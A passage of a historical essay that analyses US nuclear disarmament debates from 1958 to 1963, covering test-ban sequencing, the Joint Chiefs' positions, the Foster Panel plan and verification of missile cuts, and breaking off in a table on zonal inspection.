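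The Chiefs had found the August package "barely acceptable", and only because of its inseparability clause. They argued that the situation had since worsened, as the Soviet Union had shown unexpected progress in missiles, boasted about it, and withdrawn from the Disarmament Commission. The Chiefs saw no improvement in security that would justify giving up the clause.

The Joint Chiefs argued that Moscow would accept separable measures that served its interests, such as the suspension of nuclear tests, and refuse the others.

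The refused measures would include the cut-off, which the Chiefs thought was central to the problem. Stassen had left it for later discussion, and the Chiefs warned that it "could be lost entirely". Stopping tests would not by itself control nuclear weapons, since both sides could keep building the types they had already tested. The Chiefs quoted Eisenhower's message of 15 December to Nehru, the Indian prime minister, in which he refused to stop tests "as an isolated step" without assurance that more important measures would follow.

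Finally, the Chiefs objected to the inspection zones. The European zone covered most of NATO's installations and troops but only a small strip of the western Soviet Union. The other would have opened important American bases and industry to inspection in return for very little of comparable value in Siberia. The Chiefs recommended that the Council reject Stassen's plan and keep the basic principles of August, but stay flexible in how it presented them.

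The Chiefs' claim that Moscow would pick and choose needed more support than they gave it. Moscow could choose only among measures that Washington had offered, and Stassen meant to offer only those he thought worth having alone. Its choice would hurt the United States if a test halt was a loss in itself, or if Moscow would otherwise have accepted the cut-off to get one. The Chiefs' later memoranda make clear that they believed the first. They offered no evidence for the second, and the Soviet rejection of the August package was evidence against it. By January 1958 Washington seemed to have little chance of getting the whole package by holding out.

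Their warning about losing the cut-off is more convincing, because Stassen's plan offered only a promise to keep talking in its place. Their complaint about the zones has little to do with sequencing. The Chiefs said they had no objection to zones in those general areas, so fairer boundaries would have resolved it. Stassen had told Zorin that both sides of a zone should be comparable in significance as well as in area. The two sides of his own zone outside Europe matched in area, but the Chiefs thought they were not comparable in significance.

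### The Council meeting of 6 January 1958

When the National Security Council (1958) met three days later, Stassen said he had put off the cut-off because it needed a long and detailed inspection system and would be dangerous without one. He argued that a surprise attack required fairly few nuclear weapons, while an adequate defence against one required many more. A poorly inspected cut-off would therefore favour the attacker.

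Twining read parts of the Chiefs' paper aloud, and Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, supported it. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was also opposed. He said the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence thought that monitoring the Soviet Union would take several score stations, not eight or twelve. But he helped Stassen by conceding that the laboratories would lose momentum during a two-year halt but would not suffer a serious setback if testing then resumed.

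John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, objected mostly on diplomatic grounds. He doubted that NATO or the Senate would accept the zones, and he thought members of Congress from the West Coast were unlikely to want Soviet inspectors only in their states. He also argued that Britain would not stop testing until Congress changed the Atomic Energy Act to let it receive American weapons data. Above all, he thought a change of position so soon would look like weakness. Dulles said he might have been willing to support Stassen if the only considerations had been technical and military.

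Vice President Richard Nixon asked why the Soviet Union was pressing so hard for a halt that would leave the United States ahead. Dulles supposed Moscow already had the weapons it needed for an attack, while the United States did not have enough for its defence. Strauss expected the Soviets to test in secret and overtake the Americans. Stassen thought the Soviets feared the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, one of which might start a war that drew in both great powers. Dulles agreed but replied that the cut-off was the surest protection against that.

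Eisenhower decided to keep the August proposals "for the time being". He thought NATO might break up if the United States stopped testing before Congress had changed the law, and he did not want to name precise areas for Soviet inspection. But he agreed with Stassen that world opinion was important and did not think the plan was a retreat. On the advice of his science adviser, James Killian, he ordered studies of what each side would lose if tests stopped and whether inspectors could monitor a halt.

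The Chiefs got the decision they wanted, but largely because of arguments made by others. The President endorsed their view of the zones. His other reasons concerned timing, the allies and the disagreement among experts, all of which could change within months.

### How the test halt left the package

They had changed a good deal by April. In late March, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported on the technical losses and the feasibility of monitoring, the only questions it considered. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists the panel's members, who came from the weapons laboratories, the armed services, the CIA and other agencies. The President's Science Advisory Committee then took a broader view and concluded that an inspected test halt after Hardtack, the American series planned for that spring and summer, would serve the military interest of the United States.

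The Soviet Union added to the pressure on 4 April, when Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower that it was ending its tests unilaterally and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Eisenhower replied by offering to work together on the technical problems of controlling a halt. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Eisenhower and Dulles discussed whether this meant studying inspection for a test halt without also studying it for the cut-off. Eisenhower found the question difficult, but they agreed that control in any field would be a step forward.

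On 26 April Dulles met four outside advisers, along with Strauss, Killian and Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. He told them that it now seemed possible to break up the package, and that the government had already separated the Arctic zone. He sent the President a record of the discussion (Dulles, 1958, *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*).

Dulles then went through the other proposed measures. Strauss had suggested shutting down the plants that made fissile material, which would simplify inspection of the production cut-off, but Britain needed its plants for electricity. American and European officials disagreed about a zone in Europe. A ban on missile tests would freeze a Soviet lead. No one expected much from talks on troop levels. Dulles saw a real possibility of action only on nuclear tests.

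His main reason for acting was allied opinion. The governments of Japan, West Germany and Britain understood the American position, but their positions at home were precarious. He said that unless Washington soon showed it favoured reducing arms, it might lose all three within a few years. He asked whether better warheads were worth "moral isolation".

Killian also argued against the Chiefs on linkage. The Science Advisory Committee feared that Moscow might soon call for a ban on missile tests. If the United States acted quickly on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union would find it harder to combine the two demands. Handling a measure separately can thus keep a rival from tying it to a less acceptable demand.

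Quarles and Strauss still opposed a halt to nuclear testing. The Defense Department would accept one only in exchange for important gains elsewhere in arms control. Strauss also expected the West to be "whittled down" from 70 monitoring stations to 50, then 25, then ten or fewer. John McCloy, then an outside adviser, answered that even ten would be worthwhile, because agreeing to them would mean the Soviet Union had accepted inspection.

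McCloy, by contrast, feared that if a summit produced a test halt but nothing on Central Europe, the West would in effect have given up its position on German reunification. He proposed announcing the halt unilaterally beforehand, so that it would not require agreement at a summit.

Another adviser, General Alfred Gruenther, thought it would be hard to resume testing after a halt. Dulles suggested proceeding in steps and checking after a year whether the inspection system was being installed, which satisfied Gruenther.

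By August the State Department had turned these ideas into a proposal that went only part of the way towards Stassen's. It would separate the nuclear measures from the troop ceilings and inspection zones but keep the halt in tests tied to the cut-off. The cut-off would become a "condition subsequent", a requirement that the parties must fulfil after the agreement takes effect. Tests would stop first, for up to three years, and the United States could resume them if the cut-off did not follow.

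The Chiefs did not trust this arrangement. Twining (1958), in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, repeated that testing should halt only when the production of nuclear weapons and their materials also ended, and only after an inspection system was operating. He added that any agreement to suspend tests would be "tantamount to a permanent cessation". He thought an escape clause would probably be useless, because world opinion would stop the United States from using it even if Washington was satisfied that Moscow was cheating.

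Eisenhower went ahead on 22 August, offering to suspend American tests without waiting for Soviet agreement to the cut-off, the troop ceilings or the zones. In a later memorandum, enclosed with *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* (McElroy, 1959), the Chiefs recall that the President attached conditions and set an end date of 31 October 1959. Eisenhower was also urging a full exchange of nuclear information with Britain, according to another list in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

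Most of the objections raised in January had lost their force by then, because scientists had studied monitoring, Hardtack had produced its main results, and Britain could expect American data. No one had answered the Chiefs' argument about the cut-off as directly. Eisenhower and Dulles seem to have judged that the political harm from further testing outweighed the risk of giving it up.

### Wanting the cut-off and wanting to test

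The Chiefs had two objections to a separate test halt, and they usually presented them together. The sequencing objection was that the United States would give Moscow the halt and never get the cut-off. The other was that American forces needed weapons that only further tests could provide. Soviet acceptance of the cut-off would have resolved the first objection but not the second.

In *Nuclear Testing*, a memorandum dated 13 March 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the United States had more weapons and weapons material than the Soviet Union. If only testing stopped, the United States could keep that lead until about 1964, when rising Soviet production might close the gap. They also expected that a halt after the Hardtack tests would leave the United States at least level with the Soviet Union in weapons technology. These estimates support the case that the measures were militarily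 interdependent, although the memorandum does not put it in those terms. A test halt alone would freeze weapons design at parity but allow production to continue, which a cut-off would stop while the United States was still ahead.

The case depends on uncertain estimates. Soviet production would have risen whether or not tests stopped, so a halt would have denied the United States only the chance to offset Soviet numbers with better designs. The Chiefs admitted they had no specific intelligence on Soviet weapons, and Killian's scientists thought the United States would be ahead in warheads after Hardtack.

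Six weeks later, the emphasis had shifted to the weapons that needed more tests. The *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* of 30 April (Twining, 1958) listed small weapons for the battlefield and for use against submarines, light ones for shooting down aircraft, anti-missile warheads, warheads for the next generation of missiles, and "clean" weapons, which would produce less fallout. The Chiefs now thought that earlier studies had paid too much attention to parity with the Soviet Union. They argued that American forces needed a full range of weapons, and that a halt in testing at any time in the foreseeable future would leave them without one. A cut-off would not have supplied any of these designs, so this objection applies equally to a test halt inside a package.

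Twining still wanted to test after the decision of August 1958. In his *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* (1959), written during the moratorium, he called resumed testing vital and again asked for a complete range of weapons.

The memoranda do not show whether the Chiefs mainly wanted the cut-off itself or used it as an excuse to keep testing. Moscow had already rejected the package, so insisting on it would keep the test sites open. But the Chiefs had accepted, if only barely, the August 1957 terms, which included a test halt, and they had argued for the cut-off before they produced their long list of weapons. Whatever their motive, the sequencing argument has to be judged on its merits.

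Much of the Chiefs' argument depends on their prediction that a temporary halt in testing would become permanent. Strauss had conceded that the laboratories could recover from a two-year pause, so the weapons on Twining's list would only have been delayed unless the pause continued. If the Chiefs were right, Stassen's expiry date, Dulles's check after a year and the State Department's condition subsequent were weak protections, because each relied on a threat to resume testing that Washington would not dare to carry out.

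The same prediction also weakens the case for the package that the Chiefs wanted to keep. Under the August 1957 terms, tests would have stopped months before the cut-off began. If work on the cut-off had then stalled, the United States would have had the right to test again, but it would have faced the same world opinion against doing so. Section XI could require Moscow to sign both measures at once, but Washington could have been sure of getting the cut-off only if both took effect on the same day.

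## Did American planners hold one view of staging from 1960 to 1963?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on an inseparable package in January 1958 but opposed packages by early 1960. Twining (1960), in *Memorandum From Twining to Gates*, sent their advice to Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates before a ten-nation disarmament conference. The Chiefs wanted to avoid comprehensive plans in phased stages that carried "an obligation to move from one stage to another". They proposed that the United States name a distant goal, world peace under enforceable law, and negotiate only modest steps towards it. These steps would test Soviet intentions, keep the talks manageable and let the parties agree on one or more points "in isolation".

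The wording came almost unchanged from Charles Coolidge, who had led a joint study for the State and Defense Departments. Gates had already commented on the study's findings in *Letter From Gates to Herter*. Coolidge advised against any limit on strategic nuclear forces until there was a stable balance of deterrence, but thought that limits might then help to preserve it. His advice depended partly on timing, because he feared that within about two years the Soviet Union might have enough long-range missiles to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack, so the United States would be negotiating from weakness.

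The Chiefs put nuclear limits much later, in the "final and ultimate portion" of any arrangement. They were willing to negotiate ceilings of 2.5 million men for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and then to discuss placing some weapons in supervised depots. They would also discuss an inspection zone in Europe and advance notice of missile launches. Coolidge's list of modest steps began with finishing the test ban talks, but the Chiefs mentioned those talks only as a possible source of inspection arrangements for other measures.

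They had also changed their minds about the cut-off. In 1958 they had warned that Stassen's plan might mean losing it entirely. Now they listed it among future steps that the United States was not ready to negotiate or set a date for, and they opposed even a joint study with other governments until Washington had settled its own position.

The Chiefs had thus rejected a binding sequence but still wanted conventional forces and inspection to come first and nuclear weapons last. They liked separate measures less when the measures were nuclear. In early 1961 a small disarmament office in the State Department drafted a plan whose Stage I included separate cuts in strategic delivery vehicles and a separate cut-off. According to Walter Poole's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (2011), the Chiefs objected mainly because the measures were independent of one another.

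### The Foster Panel plan

Kennedy had already presented a three-stage plan to the United Nations when a panel under William Foster, the first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, drew up an alternative. The State Department paper *The Foster Panel Plan for General and Complete Disarmament*, dated 2 November 1961, describes six stages, beginning with strategic bombers and missiles.

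In Stage A, the United States and the Soviet Union would each hand over 30 medium jet bombers a month for destruction while their diplomats negotiated the rest. If the talks lasted more than a year, the rate would fall to 15 a month for the second year, so each country would lose at most 540 aircraft. Over the two years of Stage B, NATO and the Warsaw Pact would each cut their strategic delivery vehicles to 1,000. They would also stop making fissile material for weapons and open the first zones to inspectors. Stage C would lower the ceiling to 500 vehicles each. The two sides would wait until then to cut tanks, artillery, warships and other conventional arms by about a quarter. The last three stages would bring in all other countries and create a United Nations Peace Force.

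The panel assumed that imbalances in other weapons would not become dangerous until disarmament was well advanced. On 6 December the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected that assumption. They argued that the two alliances would soon have equal numbers of strategic vehicles, while the Soviet Union would keep its larger conventional forces. The plan, they said, "would trade off our strategic nuclear superiority for virtually no concession".

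The Chiefs feared that with fewer strategic vehicles, the United States might be unable to strike back effectively after an attack, which would tempt Moscow to strike first. They thought the European allies would need stronger conventional defences before the nuclear cuts and might not want to pay for them. They also thought a limit on numbers could start an expensive race to build better weapons. Finally, they feared that the Soviet Union would prepare in secret to leave the agreement. The United States would then start the new arms race behind, because its public and Congress would resist similar preparations and it took longer to produce strategic vehicles.

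Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, agreed with only part of this. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, he accepted that the Soviet Union must give up its conventional lead if the United States gave up its nuclear one. But he thought that even at parity the United States would probably have enough surviving weapons to deter an attack. The Pentagon's civilians and officers therefore agreed that the two concessions should be linked but disagreed about how much nuclear strength the country needed.

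### The bombers

The Chiefs also opposed destroying medium bombers, the least demanding part of Foster's plan. White House advisers had considered a similar offer for Kennedy's United Nations speech in September 1961. The Chiefs thought the timing was wrong because the confrontation over Berlin was getting worse and the Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear testing in the atmosphere. The Air Force had delayed retiring its B-47 bombers for the same reason.

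In December they added that the panel had called the scheme a "gimmick" to show earnest intent. They thought it would give the American public a false sense of security and weaken support for defence. Moscow might also call the offer deceptive, since everyone knew the United States had planned to scrap the aircraft anyway.

The Chiefs also expected the Soviets to complain about numbers. Equal cuts increase the relative advantage of the side that starts with more. With invented figures of 1,000 American bombers and 800 Soviet ones, destroying 540 on each side would leave 460 and 260. The American lead would remain 200 bombers, but the ratio would rise from 1.25 to almost 1.8.

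If Washington needed a gesture, the Chiefs preferred advance notice of large military movements, exchanges of information or limited inspection teams. These measures were also separable, but they would not have removed any weapons.

Foster persisted with his larger offer of November 1962. He wanted American negotiators to point out that the offer would retire the bombers faster than the Air Force then planned, which partly answered the charge of deception. He suggested starting on 1 July 1963. A week after that date, the "B-47/Badger deal", named after the American and Soviet aircraft, was still only a topic American diplomats were allowed to raise.

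### A first phase to test Soviet good faith

The Chiefs seemed to win the argument over missiles in March 1962. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, asked the Committee of Principals, the senior officials who reviewed disarmament policy, whether the United States should move towards parity or proportional cuts. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said parity would have to be linked to conventional reductions. He also thought 30 percent cuts in every category would leave the United States better off than letting the Soviet Union keep closing the nuclear gap. Kennedy approved the proportional approach, and American delegates presented it at Geneva in April.

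The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) were still uneasy when they commented on the April outline. They saw continuing pressure to negotiate reducing American nuclear forces in isolation, which would "seriously reduce the major military advantage we now enjoy". They wanted to treat the first phase of any agreement as a trial period, in which the Soviet Union would have to prove its good faith conclusively before the United States went on. The degree of good faith would set the speed of later steps, and anything in the latter part of Stage I or beyond would also depend on a fall in international tension.

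The idea resembles Watson's case for starting small, in which partners learn about each other while little is at stake. But Watson's partners judge each other by whether they cooperate in the agreement itself. The Chiefs did not say what would count as good faith. It could have meant destroying the promised weapons or showing restraint in Berlin and Laos. A Soviet government could therefore have carried out every early cut and still failed the test, and that risk would have reduced its incentive to take part.

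This was a weaker version of what the Chiefs had wanted in 1960. They now accepted a plan with stages but still did not want to promise in advance to move from one stage to the next.

By September 1962 the Chiefs were worried about the direction of the talks. Decker (1962), in *Memorandum from Gen. Decker to McNamara, September 10*, complained that the American position kept moving towards Soviet views while the Soviet position had hardly changed since June 1960. He warned that further accommodation would convince Moscow and neutral countries that "if they goad and wait, the United States gradually will give in". The United States would then have less leverage on every later issue. But he exaggerated Soviet firmness, since Moscow had accepted 30 percent cuts in many conventional arms in July. McNamara called the Chiefs' account an oversimplification.

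### The Soviet case and Gromyko's concession

Eleven days after Decker's memorandum, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, addressed the General Assembly in a speech recorded as *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1962). He attacked the Western idea that a "balance of fear" was the best protection against nuclear war. He argued that each government would fear that the other might lose its nerve and fire first, and would be tempted to act before it did. He compared the two sides to duellists with pistols aimed at each other's foreheads and no seconds to enforce the rules. He concluded that the only reliable protection was to destroy the weapons.

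This reasoning supports early and very deep cuts in missiles and bombers, because after a 30 percent cut both sides could still attack each other with those that remained. The reasoning doesn't address the American worry about what larger conventional armies could do once the missiles were gone.

Gromyko's concession partly met that worry. The two powers would keep "an agreed and strictly limited number" of intercontinental missiles, and some defensive missiles, until the end of Stage II, instead of giving up every delivery vehicle in Stage I. A Soviet speaker later described to the United Nations an offer to keep a limited number of missiles until disarmament was complete. The speaker cited the offer in answer to the objection that a country might be attacked while it was disarming, and added that aggression was surely no easier during disarmament than during an arms race.

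Foster told Kennedy that the proposal implied a larger percentage cut for the United States. Suppose the United States had 500 intercontinental missiles, the Soviet Union had 100, and each kept 50. The United States would give up 90 percent of its force and the Soviet Union 50 percent. The two countries would then have equal numbers of missiles, as in the Foster Panel plan but at a far lower level. Both would still have most of their conventional arms.

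Moscow may have wanted to reduce the danger of a first strike, to remove an American advantage, or both. A country with the weaker nuclear force has reason to want both. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, warned that diplomats' speeches are only surface evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted. Gromyko's speech is a good example, since he also said that Cuba was not building up forces that could threaten its neighbours when, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Soviet technicians were building launch pads there for nuclear missiles. An American spy plane found the launch pads about three weeks later, which probably made it harder to trust a promise about how many missiles Moscow would keep.

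### The meeting of 8 July 1963

With the Geneva talks stalled, Kennedy asked in May 1963 for significant measures short of general and complete disarmament. Foster's agency replied with "A Gradual Approach to Arms Control and Disarmament", which is in the file on his request in the JFK Library's *National Security Action Memoranda* (1963). By July the agency also had a bolder proposal, the Separable First-Stage. It would cut strategic delivery vehicles by 50 to 75 percent, leave conventional forces alone, and remain in force even if no second stage followed.

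| Proposal | Strategic delivery vehicles | Conventional arms |
|---|---|---|
| Foster Panel plan, November 1961 | 1,000 for each alliance, then 500 | Cut by about 25 percent in the stage with the lower ceiling |
| American outline, April 1962 | Cut by 30 percent | Cut by 30 percent in the same stage |
| Gromyko's proposal, September 1962 | A few missiles for each power until the end of Stage II | Cut by 30 percent in Stage I |
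| Separable First-Stage, July 1963 | Cut by 50 to 75 percent | No cut |

The Committee of Principals discussed both American ideas on 8 July. Foster said he wanted to know whether either was worth pursuing, and what Averell Harriman should say about missile cuts on his coming mission to Moscow. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* records the debate.

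McNamara strongly favoured the Gradual Approach and small measures like the recent "hot line" agreement for emergency messages between Washington and Moscow. He thought that deep missile cuts would make the West's nuclear threat less believable, especially to its allies, and that the West would waste its nuclear superiority without reducing Soviet conventional strength. He also thought the inspection was inadequate and the risk of war might rise. Even cutting both forces by the same percentage shrinks the gap between them. If the United States had 1,000 vehicles and the Soviet Union 400, halving both would reduce the American lead from 600 to 300.

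More generally, McNamara doubted that early missile cuts were in the American interest simply because the Soviet Union had asked for them. A Soviet request was a reasonable warning sign but a poor test of American interests, because agreements are possible only where both sides gain something. Foster admitted that Moscow might be trying to keep its advantages but thought it could have other motives. He saw Gromyko's offer as a possibly serious concession, and argued that deep cuts would reduce both the risk of war and the damage if war came.

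General Maxwell Taylor, who had become chairman of the Joint Chiefs in October 1962, agreed with McNamara and at first had nothing to add. He later asked how the plan would affect the two alliances in Europe and whether Washington would consult its allies before proposing it.

Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, questioned the assumption behind linkage. His staff had concluded that conventional forces were not so badly out of balance when NATO was compared with the Warsaw Pact instead of the United States with the Soviet Union. McNamara and Taylor disagreed. Fisher also pointed out that equal percentage cuts in conventional arms might hurt the United States more, because the Soviet Union had larger reserves of weapons. The Soviet Union could presumably have scrapped old tanks from storage, while the United States would have had to take them from active units. If Fisher was right, the link the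 Pentagon wanted could have made the imbalance worse.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said that the agency had left out conventional cuts because it thought the Defense Department preferred not to make them. But he saw no reason to replace the existing treaty outline with drastic proposals when there was no evidence of Soviet interest. He preferred to revise the outline and to negotiate absolute numbers instead of percentages.

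Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, wanted to drop this version of the Separable First-Stage but keep looking for one that might be acceptable. He warned that France and West Germany might reasonably decide to rely on their own forces if Washington proposed such cuts. Yet he thought that reduced tensions over Cuba and Berlin, and the split between Moscow and Beijing, might make new agreements possible.

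Rusk suggested that in some cases each government could report the steps it was taking, without a formal agreement. He asked what the United States would do if Moscow announced the withdrawal of ten divisions from East Germany. McNamara suggested a build-up in NATO, because the withdrawal might convince the allies that a conventional balance was within reach. A build-up would have been a discouraging response to the kind of conciliatory move Osgood recommended. Rusk doubted that the allies would build up at all after such a withdrawal.

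The Defense Department was meanwhile considering halving its production of fissile material for weapons because its needs were levelling off. Rusk thought it would be unfortunate if such a cut brought no Soviet response. A government gains little leverage by offering a concession it plans to make anyway, but the offer may still be worth making before it acts unilaterally.

Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, raised the main difficulty with a gradual approach when he asked about the "minimum stakes required to get into a serious disarmament game". If Moscow would bargain seriously only over cuts of 75 percent, small measures might never lead to large ones. McNamara thought there was too much distrust to consider such cuts, and that Washington was spending too much time on proposals with propaganda value. They disagreed about tactics, but both could be right, in which case small steps were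 all the two governments could manage and would not take them very far toward disarmament.

The meeting ended without a choice between the two papers. Rusk suggested that if Harriman was pressed about Gromyko's offer, he should say that missile cuts were under study and ask what Moscow proposed to do about conventional forces.

### Protecting the balance or protecting superiority?

The Chiefs may have opposed early missile cuts because they wanted to protect the balance between stages. If so, they should have been willing to accept nuclear parity once the Soviet Union gave up its conventional lead. Or they may have wanted to keep American nuclear superiority for its own sake, in which case no conventional concession would have been enough.

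Gilpatric made the best case for the first reading in his 1961 *Letter from Gilpatric to McCloy, August 10*. He argued that cuts in delivery vehicles were practically irreversible, while a state could quickly rebuild its conventional forces. He therefore wanted both kinds of cut to proceed together so that the United States could keep a nuclear "equalizer" against larger communist armies. But he was not asking for equal sacrifices, since he expected small American reductions and large Soviet ones as both powers approached the ceiling of 2.1 million men.

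The Chiefs used similar reasoning in December 1961. They objected to nuclear parity "without a corresponding elimination of the present Soviet conventional superiority", which suggests that they might have accepted parity if the Soviet conventional lead also disappeared. They also said that the Foster Panel had underestimated the need to link nuclear and conventional cuts. Their 1962 objection to negotiating nuclear reductions in isolation fits this reading too.

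Other passages favour the second reading. Under the 1960 principles, the United States was to keep its nuclear advantage until the Soviet Union had reduced both its conventional and nuclear forces, or until an international body could guarantee American security. In a December 1961 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeated the three conditions as a list that seems to require all of them. Conventional cuts alone would not have been enough. The Chiefs also rejected "stabilized parity" as a goal of national policy. In the spring of 1962, after Kennedy had approved linked cuts, they told McNamara that the best posture for the present was "one of nuclear superiority".

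Their support for across-the-board cuts fits both readings, because cutting everything by 30 percent would have linked nuclear weapons to conventional ones and also preserved the American nuclear lead. The readings differ only on a plan that ended the American nuclear lead and the Soviet conventional lead together. Gilpatric could accept nuclear parity on those terms, but the Chiefs' three conditions suggest that they would have asked for more.

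Kaysen came close to putting the question to McNamara in July 1963, when he asked whether McNamara would still object if a 50 percent cut in strategic forces came with a 30 percent cut in conventional arms. McNamara said he would. But he had just agreed that a 50 percent cut across the board was conceivable, so he seems to have objected to unequal percentages rather than to deep nuclear cuts as such. Taylor had sided with McNamara earlier in the meeting, but the record contains no answer from him to Kaysen's question.

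A simple wish for superiority does not fully explain the Chiefs' positions either. They opposed scrapping equal numbers of bombers, although this would have increased the American advantage in relative terms. A cut-off might have frozen an American lead in fissile material, but in August 1961 they wanted conventional reductions to come first. Gilpatric's letter offers a partial explanation: the lead was smaller than it looked because American forces needed more material for small and anti-submarine weapons. By December the Chiefs would accept a cut-off, but only with working inspections and a simultaneous test ban, among other conditions. In 1958 they had refused a test ban without a cut-off.

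Some officials thought the Chiefs were simply attaching conditions to everything. In late 1962 the Pentagon's international security office complained informally to Taylor that most of the Chiefs' studies were "so loaded with caveats" that Moscow could not accept the results even if it wanted an agreement. The Chiefs gave that complaint some support in October 1963. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, they now judged that carrying out the April 1962 outline, with its linked 30 percent cuts, would harm American interests. They objected that China would not take part in Stage I, that the inspection system was untested, and that the outline did not provide for rapid withdrawal. McNamara endorsed most of these criticisms and proposed concentrating on more modest goals.

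Two months later Foster's agency suggested a 30 percent cut in strategic vehicles alone. The Chiefs answered that American tactical nuclear weapons might not be enough to offset the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. They thus used the argument about balance against a modest cut as well as very deep ones. But they had just criticized a plan that cut conventional arms by the same 30 percent, so adding conventional cuts to this proposal would probably not have persuaded them.

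## Should the measure that is easiest to verify come first?

Governments that distrust each other have good reasons to begin with limits they can check. If each side can detect a violation soon after it happens, it can respond before the violator gains much. If violations are visible from outside the country, neither side has to admit foreign inspectors. But the weapons that are easiest to see may not be the ones that matter most, and a method that can verify a small cut may fail for a large one.

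In the Washington and London naval treaties between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship "from one source or another" before long. The treaties restrained naval building for over a decade. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none, and aircraft later sank several of the battleships covered by the treaties. The talks on armies and air forces failed because conscription could quickly enlarge an army and factories for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

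Missiles raised a similar problem. By 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I, their first agreement on strategic arms, satellites could reliably photograph launchers but not missiles. Negotiators therefore limited silos and submarines, as Coe and Vaynman note in their online appendix. A count of launchers leaves out spare missiles and warhead size.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, had raised both problems at the July 1963 meeting on missile cuts. According to the State Department's record, he said Washington knew nothing about the Soviet ability to reload launchers. He also warned that cuts by category could leave Moscow with enormous destructive power in a few missiles. Rusk asked what 15 to 20 missiles with 50-megaton warheads would do to the United States. McNamara's rough estimate was two million deaths per warhead, or 30 to 40 million in all.

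### A hidden stock of 150 missiles

At the same meeting, Wiesner said that a difference of 15 percent either way in the number of missiles was no longer thought very significant. That may be true of large forces, but the same error matters more as forces shrink. Suppose two states each declare 1,000 missiles and one of them hides another 150. Both then destroy the agreed share of their declared missiles while inspectors watch.

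| Cut | Complying state | Violator | Violator's advantage | Hidden missiles that would give a 15 percent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,150 | 15 percent | 150 |
| 30 percent | 700 | 850 | 21 percent | 105 |
| 50 percent | 500 | 650 | 30 percent | 75 |
| 75 percent | 250 | 400 | 60 percent | About 37 |

The inspectors would report full compliance in every row. The violator's advantage equals the hidden stock divided by the other state's remaining force, so it grows without limit as that force approaches zero. To keep the advantage at 15 percent after a 75 percent cut, inspectors would have to find all but about 37 of the hidden missiles.

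If each missile carries one warhead, these percentages are the share of its rival's missiles that a violator could fire at twice. After aiming one missile at each target, it would have 150 left for second shots in case the first ones fail or miss. Those would cover 15 percent of the targets before the cuts and 60 percent after the deepest cut. However, the violator could not aim at missiles on submarines whose position it did not know, so a state with enough such missiles might tolerate a large hidden stock on the other side.

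The example also assumes that the hidden stock stays the same size. If the violator secretly built 50 missiles a year during a three-year stage, it would have 300 hidden missiles by the end. After a 50 percent cut, it would have 800 missiles in total against the other side's 500. That is a 60 percent advantage, the same as the original hidden stock would give after a 75 percent cut.

### How much inspection does each cut need?

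Wiesner thought that cuts of 30 percent, and possibly 50 percent, might be safe even if inspectors visited only the factories and the places where states destroyed their weapons. Watching the factories would keep a hidden stock from growing but would not reveal one that already existed. For very deep cuts, he agreed with McCone that inspectors would have to verify the forces that states kept.

McCone was less willing to rely on intelligence to fill the gap. Existing methods could not give an accurate enough count of what the Soviet Union kept, and they revealed little about Soviet missile factories. The methods might also stop working, and Moscow could use deception against them. McCone had no evidence of Soviet camouflage, but he recalled a 1959 conversation in which Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union could hide missiles in canyons.

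He also thought the United States would have trouble using the intelligence it did have. Soviet declarations were certain to differ from American estimates, and resolving the differences would partly reveal how the Americans had made their estimates. Pressure from Congress and the public could force further disclosures. Washington might therefore know of a violation but hesitate to prove it.

The main disagreement was about the 50 percent cut. Foster said the 75 percent version of his agency's proposal included considerable means of checking retained forces. The 50 percent version relied on intelligence and on inspection of production and destruction. McCone's doubts puzzled him, because the United States already relied on intelligence to decide how many missiles to build. McNamara replied that the United States built with a "100% safety factor". If it estimated that Moscow had 500 missiles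 and prepared for 1,000, an undercount of 150 would do little harm. A treaty that held both sides to 500 would remove that margin.

McNamara's answer explains why an error acceptable in an arms race may be unacceptable under a treaty, but it does not show that a 50 percent cut was unsafe. Nobody in the recorded discussion said how large a hidden advantage would be dangerous. Without that figure, Wiesner and McCone could agree on what inspectors would miss and still disagree on whether it mattered.

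### Opening the country zone by zone

The inspection zones in the American outline of April 1962 were meant to check retained forces without opening a whole country at once. The Foster Panel had worked out a more detailed version the year before. According to the State Department, each member of NATO and the Warsaw Pact would have 12 zones. Before Stage B, each member would declare the location of its main factories, airfields and ports, and the number of strategic delivery vehicles in each zone.

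The opposing alliance would choose one zone in each country at the start, a second after eight months and a third after 16. The host could not move its vehicles in a chosen zone until inspectors had made their first search. Three zones would open in each two-year stage, so the whole country would be open by the end of Stage E, eight years after the start. Inspectors would be stationed at every key factory from the beginning, including those in unopened zones.

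In April 1962 Edward Heath told Parliament that Britain saw "considerable promise" in a sampling scheme of this kind by the American lawyer Louis Sohn (Hansard, 1962). Rusk had offered detailed plans at Geneva, but the Soviet delegation had shown no interest.

The table below shows how the scheme applies to the hidden 150 if they are all in one zone, the other side chooses zones at random, and inspectors find everything in an open zone. The limits for Stages B and C come from the panel's plan, but the limit for Stage D is invented.

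| Stage | Vehicles allowed to each alliance | Advantage from 150 hidden missiles | Zones open by the end | Chance that the hiding place is still closed |
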